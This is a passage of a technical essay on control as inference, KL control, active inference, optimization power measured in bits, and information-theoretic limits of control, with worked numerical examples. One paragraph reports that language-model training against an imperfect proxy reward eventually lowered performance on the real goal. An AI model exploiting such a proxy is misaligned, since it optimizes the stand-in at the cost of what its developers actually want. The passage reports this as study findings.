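His model adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step, which stands for whether that step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is exp(r), where r is the reward for the state and action. Rewards must not be positive, so that this is a valid probability, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures that. The model then treats optimality as something already observed: given that every step was optimal, which actions did the agent probably take? By Bayes's rule, the probability of a path is proportional to

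(probability of the path under the dynamics) × exp(total reward)

The calculation works backwards from the end, as the Bellman equation does. For each state and action, it finds the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal. The logarithm of this probability serves as a value.

If actions have no random effects, this gives sensible behaviour. An agent with one path worth 0 and another worth −1 takes the worse one with probability 0.27, like the coin. Dividing the rewards by a small number, the *temperature*, makes the agent more decisive. At a temperature of 0.1, it takes the worse path about once in 22,000 tries. Levine shows that this policy maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices, so the method approaches ordinary optimal control as the temperature goes to zero.

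*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this model is appealing in practice because every advance in approximate inference is also a possible method of control, and researchers can query the same model to recover rewards from observed behaviour.

### Assuming good luck

Plain conditioning can give the wrong answer when the environment is random. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe action with a reward of −1 and a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 0 or −10.

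| | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −1 | −5 |
| Value under plain conditioning | −1 | −0.69 |
| Chance of choosing it, plain conditioning | 42% | 58% |
| Chance of choosing it, after the repair | 98% | 2% |

The figure −0.69 is the logarithm of the average of exp(0) and exp(−10). The bad outcome adds almost nothing to this average, so replacing −10 with −1,000,000 would hardly change it. Making the agent more decisive worsens the problem, because at a temperature of 0.1 it gambles more than 99.9% of the time.

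Conditioning on success changes beliefs about everything that led to it, including luck. If the agent gambled and the step was optimal, then the gamble almost certainly paid off. That conclusion is right when things are known to have gone well, but an agent that has yet to choose doesn't know this, and it can't make the gamble pay off by assuming that it will. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this fault "optimistic inference".

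The same calculation is correct in KL control, where Todorov's controller really can bias the coin and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence. Levine likewise attributes the fault in plain conditioning to treating the agent as if it had some control over the dynamics and incurred a penalty for using it.

The repair is to fix the dynamics. *Variational inference* approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, where closeness is a KL divergence. Levine restricts the family to distributions in which the world follows its true transition probabilities and only the policy can vary. The value of an action then uses the ordinary average over next states:

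Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where V is the value of a state. In the example, the gamble is worth −5, and the agent takes it 2% of the time. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) confirms that the restriction is essential, since an unrestricted approximation tilts the dynamics towards valuable states.

This repaired policy is better for deciding what the agent should do, although it describes what probably happened, given success, less accurately. Turning the inference problem into a control problem requires someone to specify which variables the agent controls. The probability distribution doesn't contain that information, so inference alone doesn't define an agent.

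The optimism would be harmless if "success" were a real event and its probability were all that mattered. If the safe route catches a train 37% of the time and the risky route 50%, conditioning on having caught the train rightly favours the risky route. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies this kind of update, which reweights an existing policy by how often each action led to observed success. Levine's construction goes wrong because it turns a reward into the logarithm of a made-up probability, and so in effect maximizes the expected *exponential* of the reward.

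Fixing the dynamics doesn't help an agent that is unsure what the dynamics or rewards are. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) showed that control as inference ignores this uncertainty and can therefore fail on simple tasks. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) give an example in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. An agent can walk along a chain of states, at a tiny cost per step, or leave at any point with no further cost or reward. The reward at the end is fixed at either +1 or −1, but the agent doesn't know which.

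Walking to the end once would resolve the agent's uncertainty for every later attempt. But the expected reward there is zero, so walking on and leaving look about equally good, and control as inference picks each half the time. If the chain takes twenty moves, the agent needs about a million attempts to reach the end, while the best policy gets there on the first. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the optimal policy would visit each state and take each action. An agent that acts on these probabilities takes the first step half the time but then keeps going, because stopping halfway is never optimal, so it reaches the end in two attempts on average.

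### Which control problems have a twin

Todorov finds that, contrary to what Kalman's duality suggested, control and estimation problems do not generally come in pairs. In continuous time, his result covers the standard problem of nonlinear estimation, but only those control problems in which an action's effect is proportional to its size, its cost is quadratic, and the noise satisfies a strict condition. He conjectures that other control problems may have no corresponding estimation problem.

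The condition on noise has two parts, the first of which is that noise and control must act in the same directions. For the cart, this allows gusts that change the velocity, because the motor can change it too, but not jolts that shift the position directly. Todorov regards this as a significant limitation, since many systems have disturbances that their actuators can't produce.

Kappen and colleagues show that the matrix of control costs has to be proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance, so halving the variance of the noise doubles the cost of every action. A real motor's fuel use doesn't rise in this way when the air is calmer. Without any noise, the passive dynamics allow only one next state, so a KL controller can't steer at all.

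The heated room from the beginning is also outside this class, because its heater can't cool and each degree of heating adds the same cost. But an approximation is often good enough. Todorov converted an ordinary problem about when to repair a deteriorating machine into the nearest KL problem. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64% more.

Kim and Mehta dispute Todorov's explanation of why Kalman's duality was hard to extend, and attribute the difficulty to the reversal of time. The dual control problem runs backwards from the final moment, but an estimator can use only the readings that have already arrived. This causes no conflict for a linear system with Gaussian noise, because the best weights don't depend on the readings' values. The observer in the example could choose 0.6 and 0.2 in advance. In a nonlinear system, an early reading can change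 how much weight a later one deserves, for instance if the sensor is accurate only when the state is high. The weights then have to depend on earlier readings, even though the equation that determines them runs backwards from the final moment.

They argue that this left the theory incomplete for six decades, and they offer a solution for hidden Markov models, systems whose unseen state changes at random and produces noisy readings. Their approach uses a type of equation that starts from a final condition but whose solution at each moment depends only on the readings so far. Kim (2022), in *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering*, uses such an equation to define a dual control system that is controllable exactly when the hidden Markov model is observable. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) extends the approach to discrete time with finitely many states and readings.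 The smallest estimation error again equals the lowest cost in a control problem, and that problem's cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function for the filter.

These results show that calling Kalman's duality an "artifact" was too harsh. But they express estimation as control, while explaining action as inference requires expressing control as estimation, where Todorov's restrictions still apply.

### Active inference

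The boldest claim is that perception and action are a single process, which minimizes a quantity called *variational free energy*. This claim comes from *active inference*, a theory of brain function associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Variational free energy is an upper bound on how surprising an organism's observations are. Perception reduces it by changing beliefs to fit the observations, and action reduces it by changing the observations to fit the beliefs.

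The theory also represents goals as beliefs. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the model uses a probability distribution over preferred future observations instead of a reward function. Inference on the extended model then yields actions that bring about those observations.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) compares plans by their *expected free energy*, the sum of risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is the KL divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. *Ambiguity* is the average entropy of the readings given the state. Two plans that lead to the same temperatures with the same probabilities have equal risk. Suppose a thermometer that reports only "warm" or "cold" is wrong one time in ten under the first plan and reports at random under the second. The ambiguities are then 0.47 bits and 1 bit, so the agent prefers the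 first plan.

Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, argue that most of active inference is control as inference under another name. They treat real readings up to the present and desired readings afterwards as a single sequence of "measurements". Fitting a model to the whole sequence gives a sum whose first part is state estimation and whose second part is optimal control. For a linear system, the second part gives the standard optimal controller. A quadratic cost on the state is equivalent to a desired reading of zero with Gaussian error, so any cost of this kind can be written as a belief.

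I find the mathematical case for the duality persuasive, but the construction has to change its model of the measurements at the present moment. Before then, the variance describes how unreliable the sensor is, and afterwards it describes how little the agent minds a deviation. A preference also has to resist evidence that would correct a belief. If a forecaster expects a room to be at 20°C and it turns out to be at 15°C, the forecaster should expect a lower temperature next time. A thermostat that lowered its target in the same way would stop heating the room. So even if we write both beliefs and preferences as probabilities, we still need to say which is which.

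It is correct to infer good luck after observing a good outcome, but disastrous to assume that luck when planning for one. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) therefore combines two separate corrections to the usual objective, one to penalize plans that rely on fortunate events and one to make the agent seek information.

Active inference adds a search for information to control as inference. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) identifies this search with an extra entropy term in the objective. Ordinary control under partial observation already produces some information-seeking without such a term. The controller that might have reversed wiring makes a small test movement because knowing the direction lowers its expected cost. The ambiguity term also rewards clear readings when they can't affect any later decision. On the last step of a task, an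 active inference agent would still accept a slightly higher expected cost to use a better thermometer, unlike an optimal controller. This gives the theory some content of its own, although it isn't obvious that it makes an agent better off.

Whether brains work this way is an empirical question. Doya proposes a more modest hypothesis, that the back and front halves of the cerebral cortex run dual computations on similar circuits. He bases this on the similar six-layer structure found throughout the cortex, although the back half mostly handles the senses and the front half mostly handles movement and planning. Under his hypothesis, the same layer would represent the likelihood of a sensation at the back and the reward of an action at the front. He proposes testing this by recording from many neurons across several areas at once. Even if the recordings supported him, they would show two matching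 computations in different places rather than a single process.

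## Optimization power as the cost of steering

In KL control, the control cost is the KL divergence of the controlled dynamics from the passive dynamics. Both this cost and Yudkowsky's optimization power can be measured in bits. The two are equal when the only goal is to hit a target and the passive dynamics are used as the default distribution for optimization power.

### From the Bellman equation to bits

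Suppose a task lasts a fixed number of steps and no state has a cost along the way. At the end, the cost is zero if the state is in the target set and infinite if it isn't. Counting in bits, let z(x) = 2^(−v(x)), where v is the cost-to-go. At the end, z is 1 inside the target and 0 outside it. Before the end, Todorov's equation for z reduces to

z(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

One step before the end, z is therefore the probability that the passive dynamics move into the target. Two steps before the end, it is the average of those probabilities over the possible next states, and so on back to the start. It follows that

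v(x) = −log₂ (probability that the passive dynamics, starting from x, end in the target)

If the target contains every outcome at least as good as some particular outcome, the right-hand side is the optimization power of that outcome. Optimization power is therefore the fewest bits of steering needed to guarantee a result at least that good.

As in the lamp example, the best policy follows the passive dynamics conditioned on success, which mathematicians call Doob's h-transform. If the passive dynamics hit the target one time in eight, this policy makes each successful path eight times as likely, at a cost of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Any other policy that always hits the target makes some of these paths more than eight times as likely and costs more on average. Theodorou and Todorov's *Information Theoretic views of Path Integral Control* derives the general form of this bound from a single inequality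 about logarithms, without using the Bellman equation.

Researchers who study rare events in physics and chemistry already use this mathematics. In *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, Du, He and colleagues (2026) consider systems such as a molecule that rarely switches from one shape, A, to another, B. The *committor* is the probability that the molecule, unsteered, reaches B before A. They show that minus the logarithm of a slightly rescaled committor is the cost-to-go of a control problem in which a force pushes the molecule towards B. They credit Hartmann and coauthors with first treating the committor this way, in 2013. Neither paper mentions optimization power, but the only extra step is to use the set of "at least as good" outcomes as the target.

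Du and colleagues make the connection because counting successes in ordinary simulations is a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare event. A 20-bit target takes about a million unsteered runs for each success. Their method learns a steering force and the probability together, and they used it on systems as large as a small protein folding in water. The same approach could, in principle, estimate the optimization power of outcomes too rare to count.

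### A token that moves three times

A token starts at 0 and moves three times, each time up or down by 1 with equal probability. It ends at +3 or −3 with probability 1/8 each, and at +1 or −1 with probability 3/8 each.

Guaranteeing +3 costs 3 bits. The controller has to make every move go up, and turning a fair coin into a certainty costs 1 bit each time. Guaranteeing +1 or higher costs only 1 bit, because half of all unsteered tokens end there. The controller spreads this bit over the three moves:

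| Position | Moves left | Passive chance of success | Cost-to-go in bits | Best chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| +1 | 2 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Biasing the first move so that the token goes up with probability 0.75 takes 0.19 bits. The remaining steering takes 0.42 bits if the token goes up and 2 bits if it goes down. Weighted by the probabilities of those moves, the average is 0.81 bits, which brings the total to 1 bit. At +2 the token is certain to reach the target, so the controller does not bias the last move.

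With a finite penalty for missing, the best policy sometimes misses the target. If ending anywhere but +3 carries a penalty of 5 bits, the best policy reaches +3 with probability 0.82, and its total cost is 2.71 bits instead of 3. Du and colleagues similarly rescale the committor to replace an infinite penalty with a finite one and keep the steering force bounded.

### Bits scored and bits spent

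The optimization power of an outcome is the minimum number of bits of steering needed to guarantee it, but a system can reach the outcome using more or less steering than that. An unsteered token that happens to end at +3 scores 3 bits, although no steering was used. A controller that forces the moves up, up and down uses 3 bits of steering, but the token ends at +1, which scores only 1 bit.

*Path integral control in the complex plane* and *Beyond Fixed Horizons*, among other works, derive the exact size of the waste for continuous-time systems.

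In the version from *Beyond Fixed Horizons* (2025), a controller's excess cost is the KL divergence of its paths from those of the conditioned process. When the target is +1 or higher, the conditioned token takes the path (up, up, down) with probability 1/4. Forcing that path therefore has an excess cost of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the difference between its cost of 3 bits and the minimum of 1 bit.

Optimization power is a property of the whole distribution of paths, so measuring it takes either many runs or knowledge of the policy. A single run isn't enough, because a token can follow the same path by luck or by steering.

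Real controllers also have limits. Suppose the controller can raise the probability of a move in its chosen direction to at most 0.9. If it pushes up every time, it reaches +3 with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and uses 0.53 bits per move, or 1.59 bits in total. We can find a lower bound on the bits needed for this success rate by ignoring the path and recording only whether the token reached +3, because discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence (the *data-processing inequality*). Raising the chance of success from 0.125 to 0.729 has a divergence of 1.40 bits, so no controller can achieve it with fewer.

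Part of the gap between 1.59 and 1.40 bits is waste, because the controller keeps pushing after the token has moved down and can no longer reach +3. If it stops pushing after the first downward move, it succeeds equally often and uses 1.44 bits. The remaining 0.04 bits come from the limit on how strongly the controller can push. The policy that uses the fewest bits for this success rate would bias the three moves to 0.85, 0.91 and 0.95, and the last two exceed that limit. *Path integral control in the complex plane* (2026) notes more generally that the ideal distribution of paths may be one that no permitted control can produce. In that case, the minus-log formula gives only a lower bound on the bits required.

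The data-processing inequality also limits influence at a distance. Suppose a person can press or not press each of ten keys, and by default each key is pressed independently with probability 1/2. Choosing the state of all ten keys takes 10 bits of optimization. If the rest of the world works as before, the person can make a later event certain only if it had a probability of at least 1/1,024 under random pressing. The event could still be enormous, such as a rocket launch, if the keys enter the right code.

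### Utility as a code length

Yudkowsky calculates bits from only a ranking of outcomes. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, uses codes to get bits from utilities instead. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". In a code built for a world where houses are common, a pile of lumber has a long description and a finished house has a short one, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

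Any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to such a code. Let

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y), summed over every outcome y

The values of m add up to 1, so m is a probability distribution. The best code for m describes x in −log₂ m(x) bits, which is a constant minus u(x). Maximizing expected utility therefore minimizes expected description length.

In the room whose occupants assign utilities of 0, 3 and 4 to cold, cool and comfortable, these states have description lengths of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. These lengths give the following results for the three heaters compared earlier.

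| Heater | Expected utility | Expected length in bits | Length if every utility doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 2.33 | 2.31 | 3.66 |
| Steady | 3 | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| Erratic | 2 | 2.64 | 4.33 |

Unlike average optimization power, this measure ranks the heaters correctly. But the steady heater saves 0.67 bits compared with no heating, which is exactly its gain in utility, and if the utilities double, it saves 1.33 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the bits are just utilities renamed. Wentworth also notes that the scale can be chosen freely, since each utility function has a family of codes, one for every positive number that multiplies it.

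By this equivalence, a utility maximizer minimizes the expected length, which equals the entropy of the world plus the KL divergence of the world from m. If the entropy can't change, the maximizer is therefore making the world look as much as possible like the model m. If the entropy can change, the two aims can differ. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) identifies entropy as the difference between minimizing a divergence and maximizing expected utility. For example, a heater that matched m exactly would leave the room cold on 4% of mornings, cool on 32% and comfortable on 64%, with an expected utility of 3.52. A utility maximizer would make the room comfortable every morning, with an expected utility of 4.

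Wentworth proposes keeping the entropy fixed by enlarging the description of the world. If an agent can base a result on either a coin toss or a die roll, the description can include both every time, so that the agent only chooses which one determines the result. This works mathematically, but the model then includes variables that nobody cares about.

### The price of a bit

Wentworth's bits change with the units of utility because his construction sets no exchange rate between bits and utility. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, supply one. They start from three assumptions about the cost of making an uncertain event certain: the cost depends only on the event's probability, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable events. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, so an event with probability p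 costs −(1/β) log p, where β is a constant. For the token, forcing three moves that each have probability 1/2 costs the same as forcing one event with probability 1/8.

Their physical example is a box containing one molecule of gas. A piston that pushes the molecule into a fraction p of the box fixes −log₂ p bits and does work proportional to that number. At room temperature, halving the space takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Setting a coin to heads, opening a door or turning a train to face north can also fix one bit each, but the energy per bit is far greater for the train than for the molecule. Bits measure how improbable a change is, so calculating the effort it takes requires a separate conversion factor.

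In a decision, the agent starts from a default distribution p₀ and moves to a new distribution p that maximizes

expected utility − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

The *temperature*, 1/β, is the exchange rate, the amount of utility that the agent gives up for each unit of divergence. The best choice makes p(x) proportional to p₀(x)exp(βU(x)), where U is the utility. Wentworth's model m has this form, with a default that treats all outcomes as equally likely. For the same room and the same default, the results depend on the price of a bit:

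| Utility per bit | Chance of cold, cool, comfortable | Expected utility | Bits used | Utility after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0%, 6%, 94% | 3.94 | 1.26 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 4%, 32%, 64% | 3.52 | 0.46 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 21%, 36%, 43% | 2.79 | 0.05 | 2.57 |

As the penalty per bit falls to zero, the agent approaches a perfect maximizer, and as the penalty grows very large, the agent keeps to the default. A negative β describes an agent that seeks the worst outcome.

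The exchange rate removes the objection about units. If every utility doubles, the exchange rate, in utility per bit, doubles too, so the agent behaves as before and uses the same number of bits. But someone has to find the rate. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter suggests that real systems don't maximize exactly but favour better options by a rule like this one, which would make the scale of utility meaningful. In reply, someone asks where the scale would come from.

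Ortega and Braun relate β to the amount of search. In their example, an agent draws numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back and keeping the highest number seen. More draws give a better result, but each extra draw adds less. With ten values, if each draw subtracts 0.02 from the result, it is best to stop after about 35. They prove that for many draws, the distribution of the highest number is close to the one the formula gives when β equals the number of draws. This supports the link between β and search less than it seems to, because with many draws both distributions put almost all their probability on the best option. The theorem guarantees little for a handful of draws, where the limits on the agent matter most.

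The urn does help with another puzzle. An agent that calculated the best trade-off between utility and effort would need even more resources than one that simply maximized utility, because its problem would be harder. Ortega and Braun avoid this by having the agent search until its resources run out, without reasoning about them. An observer can then use the temperature to describe the agent, but it need not appear inside the agent.

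Temperature might be a better measure of an optimizer's strength than the number of bits it uses. Another commenter on the same post imagines two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. They could use very different numbers of bits at the same temperature. However, comparing the temperatures of agents with different goals requires a common unit of utility, which utility theory doesn't provide.

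Ortega and Braun also allow a separate β for each uncertain variable. It is positive for the agent's own choices and zero for events outside its control. For the earlier gamble between 0 and −10, β = 0 gives the ordinary average and β = 1 gives the over-optimistic value from plain conditioning. With β = −1, the gamble is worth −9.31, as if an opponent could bias the result. The identity between bits and cost-to-go assumes that the controller can bias every chance event under the same penalty, as it can with the token.

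### Two buttons

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure assigns vastly more bits to pressing the first.

The objection is right if the default treats all possible worlds as equally likely. If one world in 2¹⁰⁰ is the best and one in a thousand is at least as good as having a taco, the scores are 100 bits and about 10 bits. But the optimization power needed to steer depends on the starting state, and here the buttons already exist. Suppose that, by default, a passer-by presses each button with a probability of 1% and otherwise walks on. Ensuring that a particular button is pressed then takes 6.64 bits, whichever button it is, so the two outcomes are equally hard to reach, as the commenter felt they should be.

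The best world still scores slightly higher, at 6.64 bits compared with 5.64 for the taco, because both buttons lead to something at least as good as a taco. The one-bit difference comes from the ranking of outcomes, and it disappears if the target is the taco itself.

Whoever installed the buttons contributed most of the original 100 bits, because installing them lowered the cost-to-go of the best world from 100 bits to 6.64. The commenter's other examples work the same way. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert because the passive dynamics differ. Someone who is perfectly happy watching television, and would do so on nine evenings in ten anyway, scores only 0.15 bits for another evening of it.

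The commenter anticipates this kind of reply and objects that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". The link with control theory shows that the default has to describe how the world would develop from its present state if nothing steered it. The difficulty remains, because the link doesn't supply the 1%.

### Choosing the passive dynamics

The cost of the same result can vary greatly with the passive dynamics. Guaranteeing +3 costs 0.46 bits if an unsteered token moves up nine times in ten, and 9.97 bits if it moves up one time in ten. If the token never moves unless steered, the cost is infinite, because in KL control a controller can't make a transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics. The ten-key limit disappears for the same reason if the default is that nobody touches the keyboard.

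Todorov usually takes the passive dynamics to be a random walk when the states are discrete and a diffusion when they are continuous. These choices are convenient for an engineer, who can adjust the other costs until the controller works. They are harder to justify in a measure of optimization, because the amount of optimization measured depends on which passive dynamics are chosen.

Ortega and Braun instead interpret the default p₀ as how the agent would act before evaluating its options, and they attribute the randomness to the agent's limits, even if the world is deterministic. The bits then measure how far deliberation changes behaviour. A chess master whose first instinct is already the best move would use almost no bits, while a default of random legal moves would give the same move several. Both numbers are meaningful, but the first measures the effect of thinking and the second measures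 the effect of skill.

Researchers who train language models have an unusually clear default, because they can keep a copy of the model from before training. Many of them penalize the KL divergence from this base policy, which gives the same trade-off as Ortega and Braun's formula. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues that use this divergence to measure the amount of optimization. Training maximized an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, and performance on the real goal eventually began to fall as the divergence grew. The paper adds that a policy can do well on the stand-in and badly on the real goal even at a moderate divergence, so a small number of bits does not guarantee a small change in results. A tree or a bacterium has no earlier copy for comparison, so researchers have to set its passive dynamics by judging which of its processes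 count as steering.

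## How much information a controller must have

A controller can steer a great deal without observing anything. Making the token end at +3 takes 3 bits of steering, but the controller doesn't need to observe the token because it pushes up every time. The feedback heater, however, closes a temperature gap faster than constant heating only because it responds to the thermometer. Several theorems give the minimum information a controller must have had to achieve a given result. They are useful for identifying optimizers because an observer can often measure the result without access to the controller's workings.

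### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), treat control as the reduction of entropy. A successful controller brings a system from a wide range of possible states into a narrow one, so the entropy of the state falls. Let X be the state before the action, A the action and Y the state afterwards. Under a *blind* (open-loop) policy, the action doesn't depend on X. Under a *sighted* (closed-loop) policy, it does. The theorem is

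H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where H is entropy, I(X; A) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action, and B is the largest drop in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. If an observer measures a drop larger than B, the policy must have had at least the difference in bits.

Earplugs reduce noise blindly, since they do the same thing whatever the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse, so their output carries a lot of information about that sound.

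Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove the theorem by splitting a sighted policy into blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes one particular action, a. On those occasions, the initial state has the distribution p(x|a), and the result is exactly what a blind policy that always took action a would produce from that distribution. The drop in entropy is therefore at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

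H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

where H(X|A) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the action. Knowing the action can't raise the average entropy of Y, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), which is at least H(X|A) − B. The drop H(X) − H(Y) is then at most B + H(X) − H(X|A), and the last two terms are the mutual information.

Their simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can leave alone or flip. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is zero. A controller that reads the bit and flips it only if it is 1 always produces 0, using 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it has 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

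A controller can also waste information. If the bit is already 0 nine times in ten, the same faulty sensor and rule still leave it at 0 nine times in ten, so 0.21 bits of information are wasted. Sometimes a better rule would prevent the waste. Suppose a deviation and the sensor's error both have a variance of 1, so that a reading carries half a bit. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, so the variance stays at 1. Subtracting half the reading cuts the variance to 1/2, which lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

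### A guessing game with five bits

*Proof Explained*, a step-by-step guide to the theorem, applies it to a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player, who may have seen part of it, enters a string. The output is 00000 if the two strings match and the computer's string otherwise. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing should enter anything except 00000, for example 11111. The output is then 00000 if the computer picked 00000 or 11111, which has probability 2/32. The other 30 strings each keep probability 1/32, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and fill the rest with ones.

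| Bits seen | Output entropy | Drop in entropy | Information that the drop proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column is the drop minus B, or zero if that is negative. B is 1 bit in this game. A blind player achieves a 1-bit drop if the computer chooses only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000.

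The player who sees four bits has 4 bits of information, but the drop in entropy proves only 1.17. An observer can prove more of it by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, this player always matches it, the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, and the theorem proves 3 bits. The theorem's proof leaves out any information that the output carries about the action, so an observer who also records what the player enters can prove 3.06 bits without changing the starting distribution. But *Proof Explained* points out that someone who knows the actions can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

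The fifth bit reduces the output entropy from 2.83 bits to zero, which is more than the first four bits reduce it together. Touchette and Lloyd describe a bit of information as giving at most one bit of extra entropy reduction. This limit holds for the total reduction measured from B, but not for each successive bit.

### When the bound is empty

The theorem compares a sighted policy with B, the largest entropy drop a blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. It would be false if both policies had to start from the same distribution. In a harsher version of the game, a wrong entry produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer chooses between two strings with equal probability. A blind player is right half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48. A player who knows which string it is always produces 00000, so the entropy falls to 0. One bit of information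 has therefore made a difference of 3.48 bits. B is still 0, because a blind player could match the string every time if the computer always picked the same one. The sighted player's drop of 1 bit is therefore within the theorem's limit.

The drawback is that B can include possibilities that have nothing to do with the policy being assessed. Suppose the original game had a reset key that turned any string into 00000. A blind player could remove all 5 bits by pressing it, so B would be 5, and no result could prove that a player had seen anything, even if that player never used the key.

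Low entropy also doesn't show that a controller has reached its goal. A heater that always kept the room at 5°C would do as well by this measure as one that kept it at 20°C. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, but they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. There are exceptions even to this. Good poker players aim for a spread of actions, mixing raises, calls and folds in the same position, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with broadening the theorem to convex cost functions. Touchette and Lloyd mention another option, minimizing the divergence from a target distribution.

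The theorem also covers only one step and only information about the state. A controller can have exact information about the state and still choose bad actions because its model of their effects is wrong. Mutual information is therefore weaker evidence than a model of the system would be.

### Information needed to reach a goal

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail extended the theorem to policies that aim at a goal distribution, g. For each state, the *loss* is KL(g‖q), where q is the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces in that state. The policy's overall loss is the average of these losses over states. If the goal is simply to succeed, the loss in each state is minus the log of the probability of success.

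The theorem compares a policy's loss with the lowest loss any blind policy can achieve in the same world. The mutual information between action and state is at least the gap between these two losses minus a correction, which is zero if the policy reaches the goal exactly.

The argument for that exact case compares the policy with a blind copy, which chooses each action as often overall but ignores the state. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of the original's action probabilities from the copy's. By the data-processing inequality, the outcomes can't diverge by more than the actions do. The original's outcomes match the goal, so the divergence between the outcomes is the copy's loss. The mutual information is therefore at least the copy's loss, which is at least the loss of the best blind policy.

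In the simplest example, it rains on half of all days, and a person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is to be outside, with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. Without information about the weather, the best policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. This succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella also succeeds on half of all days, but it never succeeds on dry ones, so its loss is infinite. Anyone who always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

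The Touchette–Lloyd bound does not show that the person needs any information here. Suppose the person succeeds on 99 days in 100. The entropy then falls by 0.92 bits, from 1 bit for the weather to 0.08 bits for success or failure. But someone who always stays at home is certain to fail, which lowers the entropy by the full 1 bit without using any information. B is therefore at least 1 bit, which is more than the 0.92-bit drop.

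The same example shows why the extension needs a correction. If the person makes the wrong choice about the umbrella one time in a hundred, whether or not it rains, the loss is about 0.01 bits, and the gap from the best blind policy is 0.99 bits. But the choices carry only 0.92 bits of information about the weather, so the uncorrected limit would be false.

In another example, a service can fail in six ways, some more likely than others, and a policy has five actions for restoring it. Each fault has at least one action that fixes it, and the policy always picks one that works. An observer who knows the fault probabilities and which faults each action fixes can calculate the minimum information the policy needs to do this, without watching it choose.

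A simpler example shows how much this can improve on the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Suppose the six faults are equally likely, one action fixes two of them, and the other four actions fix one each. The best blind policy takes the first action a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is 2.25 bits, so a policy that never fails needs at least that much information. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem proves a minimum of only 0.26 bits. Its baseline includes a blind policy that faces five equally likely faults and always takes an action that fixes none of them. Because that policy always fails, it removes all 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The successful policy removes 2.58 bits, which is only 0.26 bits more.

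The new baseline, the lowest blind loss, is also easier to calculate than B. Finding B requires a search over all possible starting distributions, whereas the lowest blind loss can be found with an iterative procedure that starts by choosing actions at random and has a known limit on its remaining error. The baseline policy can also have some information, so an observer could measure what someone knew beyond the public weather forecast. The main disadvantage is that the observer has to know the goal, which the entropy version doesn't require.

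### What one bit of observation can unlock

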